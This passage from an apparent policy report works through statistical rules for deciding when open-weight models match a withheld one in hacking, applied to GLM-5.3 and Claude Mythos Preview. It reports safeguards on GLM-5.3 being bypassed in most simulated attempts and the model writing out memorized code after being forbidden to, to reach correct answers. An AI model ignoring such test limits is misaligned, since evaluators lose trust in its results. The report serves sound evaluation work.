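Kimi K3 found about 35 of the flaws and Mythos found 20. GLM-5.2 found only three more than Mythos, a difference that could easily be chance. GLM-5.3 found fewer than its predecessor despite being much better at building exploits, so even within hacking, one skill can improve while another gets worse.

Semgrep tested Mythos under different conditions from the other models. It could run Mythos only inside Anthropic's own security product, which looks for many kinds of flaw at once, while the other models ran without it. Semgrep also used an AI judge to match Mythos's reports to the known flaws, but a fixed matching rule for the other models' reports. The software around the model affected the results. GPT-5.6 Sol found 6.5 times as many flaws in its best setup as in its worst, where it did worse than Mythos.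 Mythos might therefore have beaten Kimi K3 in a different setup.

Overlooking an open model's strength in one skill can also do harm. A developer that withheld a model for that skill alone might keep it closed after attackers had a free substitute, and defenders might not prepare for an open model whose general scores looked unremarkable. GLM-5.2's results in summer 2026 show how easily this could happen. It matched leading U.S. models in two companies' tests of investigating attacks and finding flaws but got about half GPT-5.5's score on ExploitBench, so whether it had caught up depended on which of those skills an attacker needed.

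## Writing the parity rule

After agreeing on the skills, models and conditions to compare, the developer and the testers still have to decide what result counts as a match. Suppose the withheld model solves 60% of a set of exploit-writing tasks and the best open model solves 55%. Some people would call that parity, either because chance could explain the difference or because five points is too little to matter. Others would say the open model is still behind.

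### Three meanings of "caught up"

Let *d* be the open model's true success rate minus the withheld model's, so *d* is negative if the open model is worse. A test gives an estimate of *d* and a confidence interval, the range of values that fit the results. The intervals here leave a 5% chance of error at each end. Each meaning of "caught up" sets a different condition on the interval.

| Claim | Condition |
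|---|---|
| The open model is not significantly worse | The interval reaches zero or higher |
| The open model is worse by less than a margin Δ | The whole interval lies above −Δ |
| The open model is at least as good | The whole interval lies at or above zero |

A claim of "not significantly worse" needs very little evidence. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) explains that failing to find a difference is consistent both with equal performance and with a test too small to detect a difference. A claim of "at least as good" needs too much evidence, because if two models are exactly equal, the open one will meet that condition only 5% of the time, however large the test.

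The claim with a margin avoids both problems. Medical researchers call it non-inferiority, and Δ is the non-inferiority margin, the largest shortfall that still counts as a match. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) sets it up as a choice between two hypotheses:

*H*₀: *d* ≤ −Δ and *H*₁: *d* > −Δ.

Testers start by assuming *H*₀, that the open model is unacceptably worse, and accept *H*₁, that it is not, only if the results are strong enough to reject *H*₀.

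The table below shows the effect of this change. In the middle two columns, the withheld model solves 60% of tasks and the open model 40%, so declaring a match would be a serious mistake. In the last column, both solve 60%.

| Independent tasks per model | Unequal models pass as "not significantly worse" | Unequal models pass as "less than 10 points worse" | Equal models pass as "less than 10 points worse" |
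|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 64% | 1% | 16% |
| 70 | 22% | Under 1% | 33% |
| 300 | Under 1% | Under 1% | 80% |

Under the "not significantly worse" standard, someone who wants to declare parity has an incentive to run a small test. If the rule instead requires evidence that the open model is worse by less than a set margin, a much weaker model will almost never pass a small test, but a model that has really caught up will usually fail it too. People who want the weights released then have a reason to pay for a larger test.

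A very large test can show that an open model is significantly worse than the withheld model but still within the margin. With 3,000 tasks per model and a measured shortfall of five points, the interval would run from about three to seven points, entirely above zero but below the ten-point margin. *Through the looking glass* (Schumi and Wittes, 2011) points out that this can happen in drug trials too. The two findings are compatible, but a developer should explain this before announcing a match.

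### Two lags from the same data

Epoch AI's May 2026 analysis shows how much the definition matters. Its index scores are uncertain, so Epoch randomly resampled its benchmark results many times and recalculated the index each time. It then compared each open model with older closed models in every resample. Epoch counted an open model as having plausibly caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples, even if the closed model was ahead in the other 95%.

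By that criterion, open models lagged by four months on average. When Epoch required the open model's main score to be strictly higher, the lag rose to six months. Closed models had been gaining about 1.1 points a month, so the looser criterion allowed a shortfall of roughly two points.

The allowance depends on how noisy the scores are. If the difference between two models' scores has a standard error of two points, an open model that trails by up to 3.3 points counts as caught up. If using fewer benchmarks raises the standard error to four points, it can trail by up to 6.6 points and still count.

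Epoch was estimating a trend, and it published both figures. The looser criterion is reasonable for estimating when open models might have caught up, but meeting it would be a poor reason to publish a withheld model's weights. The strict criterion is better, though it compares only the main scores, so a slightly weaker model can still score higher by luck. Testers could also use Epoch's resamples with a margin, requiring the open model to be no more than, say, two points behind in at least 95% of them.

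### Choosing the margin

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has to decide whether a new drug is close enough to an existing one, and much of its advice also applies to AI models. EMA's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) requires researchers to fix the margin in advance and justify it by how much loss of benefit would be acceptable. If a trial of feasible size cannot rule out an important difference, researchers should admit that rather than pick a margin just because the trial can meet it.

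AI developers rarely state in advance how large a difference between two models would still count as equivalence. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to the original and found that none had a numerical margin stated in advance.

For a hazardous skill, the margin should reflect how much the shortfall would hinder an attacker. A ten-point shortfall from 60% success to 50% raises the average number of attempts per success from 1.7 to 2, which would hardly matter to most attackers. A ten-point shortfall from 12% to 2% raises it from about 8 to 50. A margin in percentage points therefore makes sense only for tasks of medium difficulty. On harder tasks, the rule should instead limit the ratio between the success rates.

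A sensible margin is useless if the test doesn't separate strong models from weak ones. Schumi and Wittes warn that non-inferiority trials "tend to reward the careless", because sloppy work blurs real differences. Saturated benchmarks also blur them. For example, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Mythos Preview on CAISI's nearly saturated science and mathematics tests, but not on ExploitBench.

A trial has what the EMA calls assay sensitivity if it can detect real differences between treatments. The best way to check is to include a third group that receives a placebo, which the established drug should clearly beat. Testers can use an older model known to be weaker in place of the placebo. For Mythos Preview, that could be Claude Opus 4.6, which did far worse on ExploitGym. If the withheld model does not clearly beat the older model on a test, an open-weight model's matching score on that test is little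 evidence that it has caught up.

### How many tasks a margin needs

The number of tasks each model has to attempt is

*n* = ((*z*₁ + *z*₂) × *s* / Δ)².

Here *z*₁ is 1.645, which gives a 5% chance of wrongly declaring a match when the shortfall equals the margin, and *z*₂ is 0.842, which gives truly equal models an 80% chance of passing (80% power). The term *s* measures how much the difference between the models varies from task to task. If the models attempt separate tasks and each succeeds with probability *p*, then *s* = √(2*p*(1 − *p*)).

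When both models solve 60% of tasks, *s* is 0.693. For a ten-point margin,

*n* = (2.487 × 0.693 / 0.10)² ≈ 297,

or about 300 tasks per model. Halving the margin takes four times as many.

| Independent tasks per model | Smallest margin the test supports |
|---|---|
| 41 | 27 points |
| 70 | 21 points |
| 100 | 17 points |
| 300 | 10 points |
| 1,190 | 5 points |

ExploitBench has 41 tasks and AISI's July comparison used 70 short ones, so by this calculation neither can support a narrow margin. In CAISI's test, GPT-5.5 trailed Mythos Preview by 16.5 points on ExploitBench. That is a large gap in a dangerous skill, yet an open model at GPT-5.5's level would count as a match under a 27-point margin. ExploitBench gives partial credit, which usually makes scores less noisy than pass-or-fail scoring, so the margin it needs may be somewhat smaller than 27 points.

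These figures may also be wrong because the formula relies on a normal approximation. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found in *Position* that error bars based on this approximation are usually far too narrow for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. Testers with 41 or 70 tasks should use one of the alternatives they recommend, such as Bayesian methods, for the final analysis.

The formula also assumes that the two models are exactly equal. If the open model is actually five points worse, it still counts as a match under a ten-point margin, but a 300-task test would confirm this only about 35% of the time. Singh notes that the required number of tasks grows without limit as the true shortfall approaches the margin. A developer should therefore expect some real matches to fail the test.

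Running 300 tasks is affordable. They would cost about $4,600 at the average price AISI reported for Claude Opus 4.6 on short tasks that it solved reliably. Writing 300 good, private tasks in a hazardous field is probably much harder than paying to run them. ExploitGym already has 898 exploit-writing tasks. Mythos Preview solved about 17% of them, which would support a margin of 4.5 points if the tasks were independent. But 4.5 points is about a quarter of that success rate, so even a set this large cannot show that two models are nearly identical.

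### Getting more from the same tasks

Testers can reduce the noise by giving both models the same tasks and comparing the results one task at a time. If the set happens to contain many hard tasks, both scores fall and the difference between them changes less. With one attempt per task and equal scores, *s* becomes the square root of the disagreement rate, the share of tasks that exactly one model solves.

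Two models that each solve 60% of tasks, with no tendency to solve the same ones, disagree on 48% of them, so pairing gains nothing. If they disagree on only 20%, a ten-point margin requires about 124 tasks instead of 297, and the margin falls to about 13 points for 70 tasks and about 17 points for 41. Singh found a typical disagreement rate of 12% between compressed models and their originals. Models from different companies probably disagree more, so testers should measure the rate in a pilot.

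Testers can also use the disagreement rate to estimate marginal risk. Suppose the withheld model and the open model each solve 60% of tasks and disagree on 20%. Each then solves 10% that the other does not. Publishing the withheld model would raise the share of tasks that an attacker can do with at least one of them from 60% to 70%, even though the two models have the same score. Some of these extra successes may be luck, so testers should repeat the tasks on which the models disagreed. If the withheld model still solves a group of tasks that no open model can, experts should check whether those tasks share a dangerous technique.

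Repeating every task reduces the noise from a model's luck on each attempt, but not the noise from which tasks the testers happened to choose (Miller, 2024, *Adding Error Bars to Evals*). In Miller's example, where the chance of success varies evenly across tasks from 0% to 100%, luck accounts for two-thirds of the variance, so even unlimited attempts would leave a third of it.

Under Miller's assumptions, AISI's 350 attempts at 70 tasks give about as much precision as 150 independent tasks with one attempt each. They support a margin of about 14 points without pairing. Treating the 350 attempts as separate tasks would wrongly give a margin of 9 points.

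Different tasks can also be too similar. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, compared sets of 100 mathematics problems. When each problem came from a different template, scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points from one set to the next. With ten variants of each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points. If each source supplies *m* tasks and results within a source have a correlation of *ρ*, a standard approximation is that

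effective number of tasks = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*).

Qiu found that *ρ* was typically about 0.03 for programming tasks from the same software project and 0.74 for variants of one mathematics template. With ten tasks per source, 300 tasks would be worth about 230 independent ones if *ρ* were 0.03 and 39 if it were 0.74. Testers can estimate *ρ* from earlier models' results before testing the withheld one, although for a paired comparison they need the correlation between differences in score.

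All 41 ExploitBench flaws come from V8, so its results cannot show how much the gap between two models would change with other software, even if testers make many attempts at each flaw.

A cyber range is an extreme case because every attempt follows the same scenario. Repeated attempts can still measure how often a model completes that particular range. At completion rates near 60%, showing that one model trails another by less than 20 points takes about 75 attempts per model, whereas AISI made ten. At $85 an attempt, 75 attempts would cost about $6,400 per model.

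### Combining several hazards

A developer may have withheld a model because of several skills. Parity needs to be decided separately for each skill, because an average can hide a weakness. The rule could then require open models to pass the tests for every skill or for only one.

*Co-Primary and Multiple Primary Endpoints*, a text on trial design, describes the stricter version as appropriate when a claim depends on every result. A parity claim does, because publishing the weights releases every skill at once.

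Accepting any one pass also gives chance more opportunities. Suppose open models fall short by the full margin on five skills. Each test wrongly declares a match 5% of the time, so the chance of at least one false match is

1 − 0.95⁵ = 23%.

Requiring all five has a cost too. If every test has 80% power and the results are independent, open models that truly match on all five will pass only

0.8⁵ = 33%

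of the time. The developer would miss real parity in two cases out of three. To recognize it 80% of the time overall, each test needs about 96% power, which raises the requirement from 300 tasks to about 540 without pairing. The extra tasks are a better solution than dropping a hazard or widening the margin.

Open developers keep releasing models, so testers will apply the rule repeatedly. If ten successive models all fall short by exactly the margin on one skill, the chance that at least one passes is 40% at the 5% level and about 10% at the 1% level. Using new tasks for each round also helps, because open developers may have trained on the old ones.

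Schumi and Wittes describe another danger of repeated comparisons, which they call biocreep. Researchers show that drug B is not much worse than drug A, then that drug C is not much worse than B, and so on until the latest drug is much worse than the first. The same could happen if testers replaced the withheld model with a public model that scored within ten points of it. An open model within ten points of that stand-in could be almost twenty points below the withheld model. The final test should therefore always use the withheld model.

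### Who has to prove what

Any rule can make two mistakes. It can release a model when open models have not really caught up, or keep the weights closed when they have. Let *q* be the probability of true parity, *C* the cost of a wrong release and *D* the cost of a needless delay. Publishing is better on average only if *qD* is greater than (1 − *q*)*C*, which means that

*q* > *C* / (*C* + *D*).

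If a wrong release is 20 times as bad as a needless delay, *q* has to be over 20/21, or about 95%. The threshold is about 83% if a wrong release is five times as bad, and about 99% if it is 100 times as bad.

A high ratio seems reasonable because a release, unlike a delay, cannot be reversed. But if open models would reach the same level four months later anyway, a wrong release brings the danger forward by only four months, and the public gets the benefits earlier too. Whether this justifies a lower ratio depends on how much harm attackers could do in that time and whether defenders would use it well. The forecast could also be wrong, and other developers could build on the released weights to advance faster. A developer should publish the ratio it used, since outsiders may reasonably disagree with it.

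Passing a test at the 5% level does not make parity 95% probable. If the test has 80% power, an open model equal to the withheld one passes 80% of the time, and one that falls short by the margin passes 5% of the time. A pass therefore multiplies the odds of parity by 16. Someone who thought parity 30% likely beforehand should now think it 87% likely. To reach 95%, they would have had to start at 56% or more. If the open model might be much further behind than the margin, a pass is somewhat stronger evidence, because such a model would almost never pass.

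A stricter test can make up for a low starting probability. At the 1% level with 80% power, a pass multiplies the odds by 80, which is enough if the starting probability was at least 20%. This test requires about 480 tasks without pairing. An index score close to the withheld model's can also justify a higher starting probability.

If the burden of proof is on release, a developer that prefers to keep its weights closed could run tests too small for any model to pass. The rule therefore needs to set a minimum statistical power and a deadline for testing, as well as a margin.

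### The November 2026 framework

In November 2026 Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organization, and Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, published guidance on when and how to release advanced open-weight models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) compares a planned open release with the best closed models and bases the safety work on the result.

| Planned open model | Recommended safety work |
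|---|---|
| Exceeds the closed frontier | The most intensive testing before release, an outside audit and continuous monitoring afterward |
| At parity with the closed frontier | Standardized tests and shared safety guidance |
| Well below the closed frontier | Simplified tests and self-governance by the community and industry |

The framework doesn't define "parity" or "well below" with a number, and it has no tier for a model that is slightly behind. GLM-5.3 came within five points of Mythos Preview on Epoch's cyber index, and people could disagree about whether that is parity.

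Tse and colleagues measure marginal risk against a baseline that includes existing tools and closed models, whereas a parity rule counts only open-weight models. An open model that matches the best closed models can still add a great deal of risk if no other open model comes close.

The framework does have a useful list of "delta evaluation triggers", events after which developers should retest the affected parts. These are material changes to the training data, post-training methods, model design, tools and agent abilities, or form of release. The post-training that turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3 would qualify.

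Tse and colleagues also want developers to judge an open model by the most that a well-resourced attacker could make it do through fine-tuning. They then sort releases by the risk that remains. Developers can release the weights of a green-zone model without extra measures. A yellow-zone model needs measures such as staged release or access for approved researchers only. If a model falls in the red zone, the developer suspends its release. Since small increases in risk can add up over several releases, developers should periodically review the thresholds.

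These zones could supplement a parity rule, because a withheld model in the red zone stays there even if an open model matches it.

The withholding developer cannot rely on open developers to supply the evidence. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez et al., 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released from January 2025 to April 2026. Only one met all four of the evaluation practices it proposes, and most met none. A parity rule must therefore include its own tests of the open models.

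### A sample rule

The rule below is for a hypothetical developer that withheld a model because of five hazardous skills, including hacking. It uses a margin of ten percentage points and a 1% significance level. If the models disagree on a fifth of the tasks, about 330 independent tasks per skill would give equally capable models an 80% chance of passing all five tests. These numbers are examples, and the remaining details are in the form in the section on choosing models and conditions.

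1. The developer will publish the exact file whose hash it posted when it announced the restriction, provided that an independent tester finds a match on all five skills and on long attacks.
2. The tester begins hazard testing when an open-weight model comes within five points of the withheld model on a frozen version of a named capability index, or on a fixed date if that comes first. The tester then gives every major open release a quick check, including new versions of old base models. An index score alone never leads to publication.
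3. For each skill, both sides attempt the same 330 or more private tasks, drawn from many sources. The tester removes refusals and gives both sides equal tools, budgets and further training. The withheld model must solve between 40% and 80% of the tasks and clearly beat an older, weaker model on them.
4. An open model matches on a skill if the tester can rule out a shortfall of ten points or more, with at most a 1% chance of error. Different open models may match on different skills.
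5. For long attacks, each side makes 75 attempts on each of three cyber ranges, and open models may work together within the same budget. The tester must be able to rule out a shortfall of 20 points in the average completion rate, again with at most a 1% chance of error.
6. If the models disagree on more tasks than expected, the tester adds tasks and leaves the margin unchanged. The weights stay closed in the meantime. The developer pays for the work, and the tester has to finish within three months of starting.
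7. The tester publishes the number of tasks that both sides solved, that neither solved and that only one solved, without hazardous details. If the withheld model repeatedly solves a group of tasks that no open model can, outside experts decide whether they amount to a separate hazardous skill. If they do, the developer adds it to the list, and open models have to match that skill too.

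## A worked case with Claude Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, largely because of its skill at building exploits. In late August Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which seemed to have much of the same skill. Z.ai, Anthropic, Epoch AI, Irregular and two governments have since published evidence on how good GLM-5.3 is at hacking. A developer could use this evidence to declare parity or to keep waiting, depending on the test and the rule.

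### The release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but delayed the weights for two weeks, citing the model's hacking skill, Axios reported that day. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai spent the time on safety tests with vetted security partners. The model card published with the weights on Hugging Face says that hacking skill "developed faster than we expected" during post-training, although Z.ai had deliberately included security data.

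The sources differ by three days on when the weights came out. KIberblick gives 28 August, the promised date, while the technology site noze, in *GLM-5.3: the weights, the licence and the benchmark method* (2026), reports that they arrived early, on the 25th. GLM-5.3 therefore became available to download 140 or 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In May, Cheng and colleagues predicted that models of this level would become widely available in 6 to 12 months. If GLM-5.3 is one, it arrived only about three months after that prediction.

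Z.ai said it had trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, according to Baptista and Chen at Reuters. These measures seem to do little to stop a determined user. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic used simple techniques to get past them in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts the cost of removing the safeguards at about $1,200. GLM-5.3's scores are therefore probably close to the performance an attacker could get from it.

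### Reproducing known flaws

Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws by crashing a program. Z.ai's table lists a score of 83.8% for "Fable 5 (w/ fallback)", the public model whose safeguards pass some requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Press coverage often attributed that 83.8% instead to Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's newer restricted model, when comparing it with GLM-5.3.

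The same column gives 78.0 on ExploitBench. That is surprisingly high for a model that should have handed many of the exploit-writing tasks to Opus 4.8, which scored only 40.0, so the figures may be for Mythos 5 instead. Either way, they are for a later model than Mythos Preview and can't show whether GLM-5.3 had caught up with Mythos Preview.

*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* gives CyberGym scores of 83.1% for Mythos Preview and 66.6% for Claude Opus 4.6. GLM-5.3 scored 1.4 points higher than Mythos Preview, but with 1,507 tasks, chance alone could produce a difference that small.

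The test conditions may also have favored one model. Z.ai set no time limit, allowed one attempt per task, and ran the agent in the task's container, the isolated environment that holds the program. It removed the project's version history and limited internet access to a few approved sites so the model couldn't look up the fix. If Anthropic imposed a time limit in its April test, for example, the true gap could be a little different.

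The larger problem is that CyberGym no longer separates models that differ greatly at building exploits. Z.ai reports that GLM-5.2 scored 77.2% on it, just under six points behind Mythos Preview. CyberGym has enough tasks that a rule allowing a ten-point shortfall would have accepted GLM-5.2 when it came out in June. Yet GLM-5.2 got less than half of Mythos Preview's score on ExploitBench. GLM-5.3 has very probably matched Mythos Preview at reproducing known flaws, but weaker open models had more or less done so already.

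### Average scores for building exploits

ExploitBench gives partial credit for progress toward taking over V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. Z.ai reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3. Published scores for Mythos Preview depend on who ran the test and how. CAISI measured 57.2% in July. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* gives averages of 9.55 out of 16 abilities (60%) when the model worked alone and 9.90 (62%) when the software prompted it to keep going or finish up.

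Z.ai ran each task three times and credited the model with every ability it showed in any run. The resulting score is never lower than the average of the three runs. Suppose a model shows eight abilities in one run and four of the same eight in each of the others. It scores 8 out of 16 under Z.ai's method, but its average is 5.3. A tester who averaged the runs for Mythos Preview and combined them for GLM-5.3 would make the open model look better than it is.

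Three other models make it possible to check how far the testers' scores differ.

| Model | Score published by Z.ai | Score from government testers |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 24.4 | 21.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 32.2 | 32 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.0 | 38.1 |

Z.ai's figures are 0.2 to 3.0 points higher. If the same is true for GLM-5.3, government testers would have given it roughly 51% to 54%, three to six points below Mythos Preview. This gap is small for a test with 41 tasks, and much smaller than the roughly 36-point gap between GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview in CAISI's test.

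GLM-5.3 does less well against Mythos Preview on ExploitGym, which gives no partial credit. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 succeeded on 105 of 869 tasks (12.1%), while Cheng and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of 898 (17.5%) with the same nominal limit of two hours per task. If the tasks were independent, the 95% interval for GLM-5.3's 5.4-point shortfall would be about 2 to 9 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

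Z.ai's set had 29 fewer tasks, but GLM-5.3 would still have trailed Mythos Preview if it had solved all 29, which would have brought its total to 134 successes. When Z.ai allowed six hours, GLM-5.3 reached 130 successes, or 15.0%, which is below Mythos Preview's rate in two hours.

The two developers also measured their two-hour limits differently. Anthropic used clock time, whereas Z.ai adjusted for how fast each model typically produces tokens. Z.ai assumed 115 tokens a second for GLM-5.3, so a slow server would not use up the model's time. The limits may therefore have allowed different amounts of work.

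The definition of success matters even more. Mythos Preview's 157 successes all used the flaw the task was about, and its total rises to 226 if exploits that used other flaws also count. Z.ai doesn't specify which definition it used for GLM-5.3's 105 successes. If it counted any working exploit, 105 should be compared with 226, and GLM-5.3's success rate was less than half of Mythos Preview's.

### Fifty exploits against 56

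Anthropic's September study is the most direct comparison because the same team ran both models. According to Vonk, GLM-5.3 built a complete V8 exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410. The success rates are 12.2% and 13.7%, so

*d* = 12.2% − 13.7% = −1.5 points.

If all the attempts were independent, the standard error of that difference would be

√(0.122 × 0.878 / 410 + 0.137 × 0.863 / 410) = 0.0234,

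or 2.34 points. The 95% interval is then

−1.5 ± 1.96 × 2.34 = −6.1 to +3.1 points.

GLM-5.3 could be slightly better than Mythos Preview or about six percentage points worse. A six-point shortfall is 44% of Mythos Preview's own success rate, and it would mean that an attacker needs about 13 attempts per exploit with GLM-5.3, compared with about seven with Mythos Preview. The interval for the ratio of GLM-5.3's rate to Mythos Preview's, which also allows for uncertainty in Mythos Preview's rate, is 0.63 to 1.27. By that measure, the largest plausible shortfall is 37% rather than 44%.

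The attempts were probably not independent. ExploitBench has 41 flaws, so 410 attempts per model suggests ten at each flaw, and a model that can exploit a flaw once can often do so again. If both models succeed on the same flaws about equally often, the difference between them is more certain than the calculation suggests, at least for these 41 flaws. But if each model always succeeds on a different set of five or six flaws and always fails on the others, the comparison rests on about 11 flaws instead of 820 attempts, and replacing a few flaws in the benchmark could reverse the result. Publishing each model's number of successes on each flaw would show which case is closer to the truth.

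Those counts would also show whether Mythos Preview can exploit flaws that GLM-5.3 can't. If it can, publishing its weights would add to what attackers can do, even though the totals are similar.

Mythos Preview's September result also looks low beside its earlier one. In the original ExploitBench study, it took over the program with 18 of the 41 flaws in three attempts at each. At September's success rate of 13.7%, those 123 attempts would produce about 17 successes, some of them repeats on the same flaw. Anthropic may have made the September test harder or counted success more strictly. Neither change would bias the comparison between the two models if both were tested under the same conditions, but the possibility is a reason not to compare the 50 successes with the results from May.

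Anthropic ran a second test, with 100 tasks based on flaws in open-source projects. Vonk reports that GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in 4% of the tasks and Mythos Preview in 6%. Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 scored zero, and Anthropic took this as evidence that GLM-5.3 had crossed a threshold. The result suggests that GLM-5.3 can do something its predecessor couldn't, but it is poor evidence that GLM-5.3 equals Mythos Preview. If each model made one attempt per task, the 95% interval for the difference would run from GLM-5.3 being eight points worse to it being four points better.

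Fasano and colleagues wrote that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived", by which they meant models with a similar kind of ability. Their results support that description but don't rule out a difference large enough to matter.

### Attacks on networks and real software

A model has to do more than write an exploit to take over a network. In Irregular's October evaluation, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though GLM-5.3 still trailed the leaders. GLM-5.2 had never completed an attack on the same benchmark.

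Epoch AI lists Mythos Preview at 29.2% on this benchmark, which is probably an average over repeated attempts because it doesn't correspond to a whole number of the 13 scenarios. GLM-5.3 never completed ten of the scenarios, so its average is at most 23%, and lower if it failed any attempt at the other three. Mythos Preview therefore appears to be ahead, assuming Irregular used the same scenarios and budget for both. The UK AI Security Institute's July comparison of open and closed models on its cyber ranges came before GLM-5.3.

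Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 often relied on memory, according to Pogorelec (2026), *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. In tests separate from the 13 attacks, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them, without forbidding it to use memorized code. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had reconstructed some of the original code from memory, which sometimes gave it an early clue and sometimes supported a finding it had already made. In other tests, Irregular forbade the model to write out memorized code, but GLM-5.3 repeatedly wrote it out anyway and used it to reach correct answers.

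This casts some doubt on tests that use old public flaws, including CyberGym, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, but it doesn't invalidate the three completed attacks. Z.ai's precautions could stop GLM-5.3 from looking up a fix but not from using one it had memorized. According to Irregular, closed models also use memorized fixes, so Mythos Preview may have had the same advantage. But GLM-5.3 is newer, so public discussion of these flaws had several more months to enter its training data. Testers could avoid the problem by comparing both models on unpublished flaws.

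The Firefox experiment by Ament and colleagues came closer to this. GLM-5.3 built exploits from security fixes that had not yet reached users. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) add in a November issue of *The Epoch Brief* that the model worked without human input and that the resulting web pages could read a visitor's files and send them to the attacker. Ament and colleagues couldn't get the same result with Chrome, though they thought better prompting or a stronger model might succeed.

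In a similar case, an Anthropic researcher let GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of supervision. Vonk reports that the model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a page that could read files on a visitor's computer. These results make it hard to dismiss GLM-5.3's scores as artifacts of artificial tests. They don't show that it matches Mythos Preview, because nobody has published results for Mythos Preview on the same task with the same budget.

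### Government assessments and Epoch's index

On 17 September CAISI published its own assessment, which Fasano and colleagues cite. CAISI found that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model at hacking. This makes GLM-5.3 the right open model to compare with Mythos Preview, but doesn't show whether it would outperform Mythos Preview.

Japan's AI Safety Institute, part of a government information-technology agency, found in an evaluation published on 30 October that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as GLM-5.2 at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). This supports Z.ai's own figures, which show a similar improvement. Again, the comparison is with an older open model.

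Epoch AI's cyber index includes both models, and Mantell and Stewart give GLM-5.3 a score of 160 and Mythos Preview 165. Lee and Barry reported a lag of six to seven months behind the closed frontier in October. Mythos Preview is a fixed target, so the five-point gap is the relevant measure here.

A five-point gap on the index implies a larger gap in scores on tests where scores rise faster with capability. If GLM-5.3 solved half the tasks in a set, then by the index's formula Mythos Preview should solve 60% of them if scores rise as slowly as on WeirdML, and 74% if they rise as quickly as on ARC-AGI.

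The gap might also be partly noise, since some scores are based on only a few tests. In November, Epoch introduced a method for its general index that gives the probability that one model is better than another. Bogaart and colleagues report a 99% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, which had trailed it by about three points. The cyber index uses fewer tests, so a gap of the same size would be less certain. It would be much more useful for deciding parity if Epoch published the probability that GLM-5.3 is within an agreed number of points of Mythos Preview.

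### The verdict under each rule

Four tests have enough data to apply the previous section's definitions of "caught up". The table adds a rule that GLM-5.3 must have at least 80% of Mythos Preview's success rate, so an attacker would need at most a quarter more attempts. All four rules use a 5% chance of error and treat attempts as independent. "Not shown" means the results fit the claim but don't establish it.

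| Test | GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview | Not significantly worse | Less than 10 points worse | At least 80% of the success rate | At least as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 84.5% and 83.1% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not shown |
| Complete V8 exploits | 12.2% and 13.7% | Yes | Yes | Not shown | Not shown |
| Anthropic's open-source test | 4% and 6% | Yes | Yes | Not shown | Not shown |
| ExploitGym, two hours | 12.1% and 17.5% | No | Yes | Not shown | No |

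The results on CyberGym and ExploitGym differ mainly because the two benchmarks test different skills. GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview at making a program crash but succeeds less often at turning flaws into working exploits. Choosing a different margin would not remove that difference. A developer that withheld a model because of its exploit-writing should give the CyberGym result little weight.

The numbers are the same in every column, so the choice of margin explains why the V8 result passes two rules and fails the others. A ten-point margin is far too generous here, because a model that succeeded only 4% of the time would be within ten points of Mythos Preview. The sample rule in the previous section avoids this mistake by requiring tasks that the withheld model solves 40% to 80% of the time. None of the three exploit-writing tests meets that condition.

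Another disagreement comes from test size. GLM-5.3 had about two-thirds of Mythos Preview's success rate on both Anthropic's open-source test and ExploitGym, but it counts as "not significantly worse" only on the smaller test, where the two models had ten successes between them. To show that GLM-5.3 has at least 80% of Mythos Preview's success rate on V8, testers would need about 1,600 independent attempts per model, assuming the models are equal. More attempts at the same 41 flaws would not be independent.

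All three exploit-writing results are consistent with GLM-5.3 succeeding about three-quarters as often as Mythos Preview, even though they appear to conflict in the table. Combining them, with more weight on the larger tests, gives a ratio of GLM-5.3's success rate to Mythos Preview's of about 0.74, with a 95% interval of 0.61 to 0.90. The estimate is crude because the tests overlap and Z.ai supplied one of the scores. At that ratio, an attacker using GLM-5.3 would need about 35% more attempts per exploit than one using Mythos Preview.

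GLM-5.3 was therefore probably close to Mythos Preview at building exploits, but somewhat behind. Someone could reasonably call that parity if the expected attacker can easily try again. Parity would be a poor description if the attacker gets only one chance, or if Mythos Preview can exploit a class of flaws that GLM-5.3 can't.

The sample rule would have kept the weights closed. It requires stronger evidence on exploit-writing. It also requires the open-weight model to match the withheld one on long attacks and every other hazardous skill the developer has named. Irregular's results suggest that GLM-5.3 falls short on long attacks.

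### Lambert's objection

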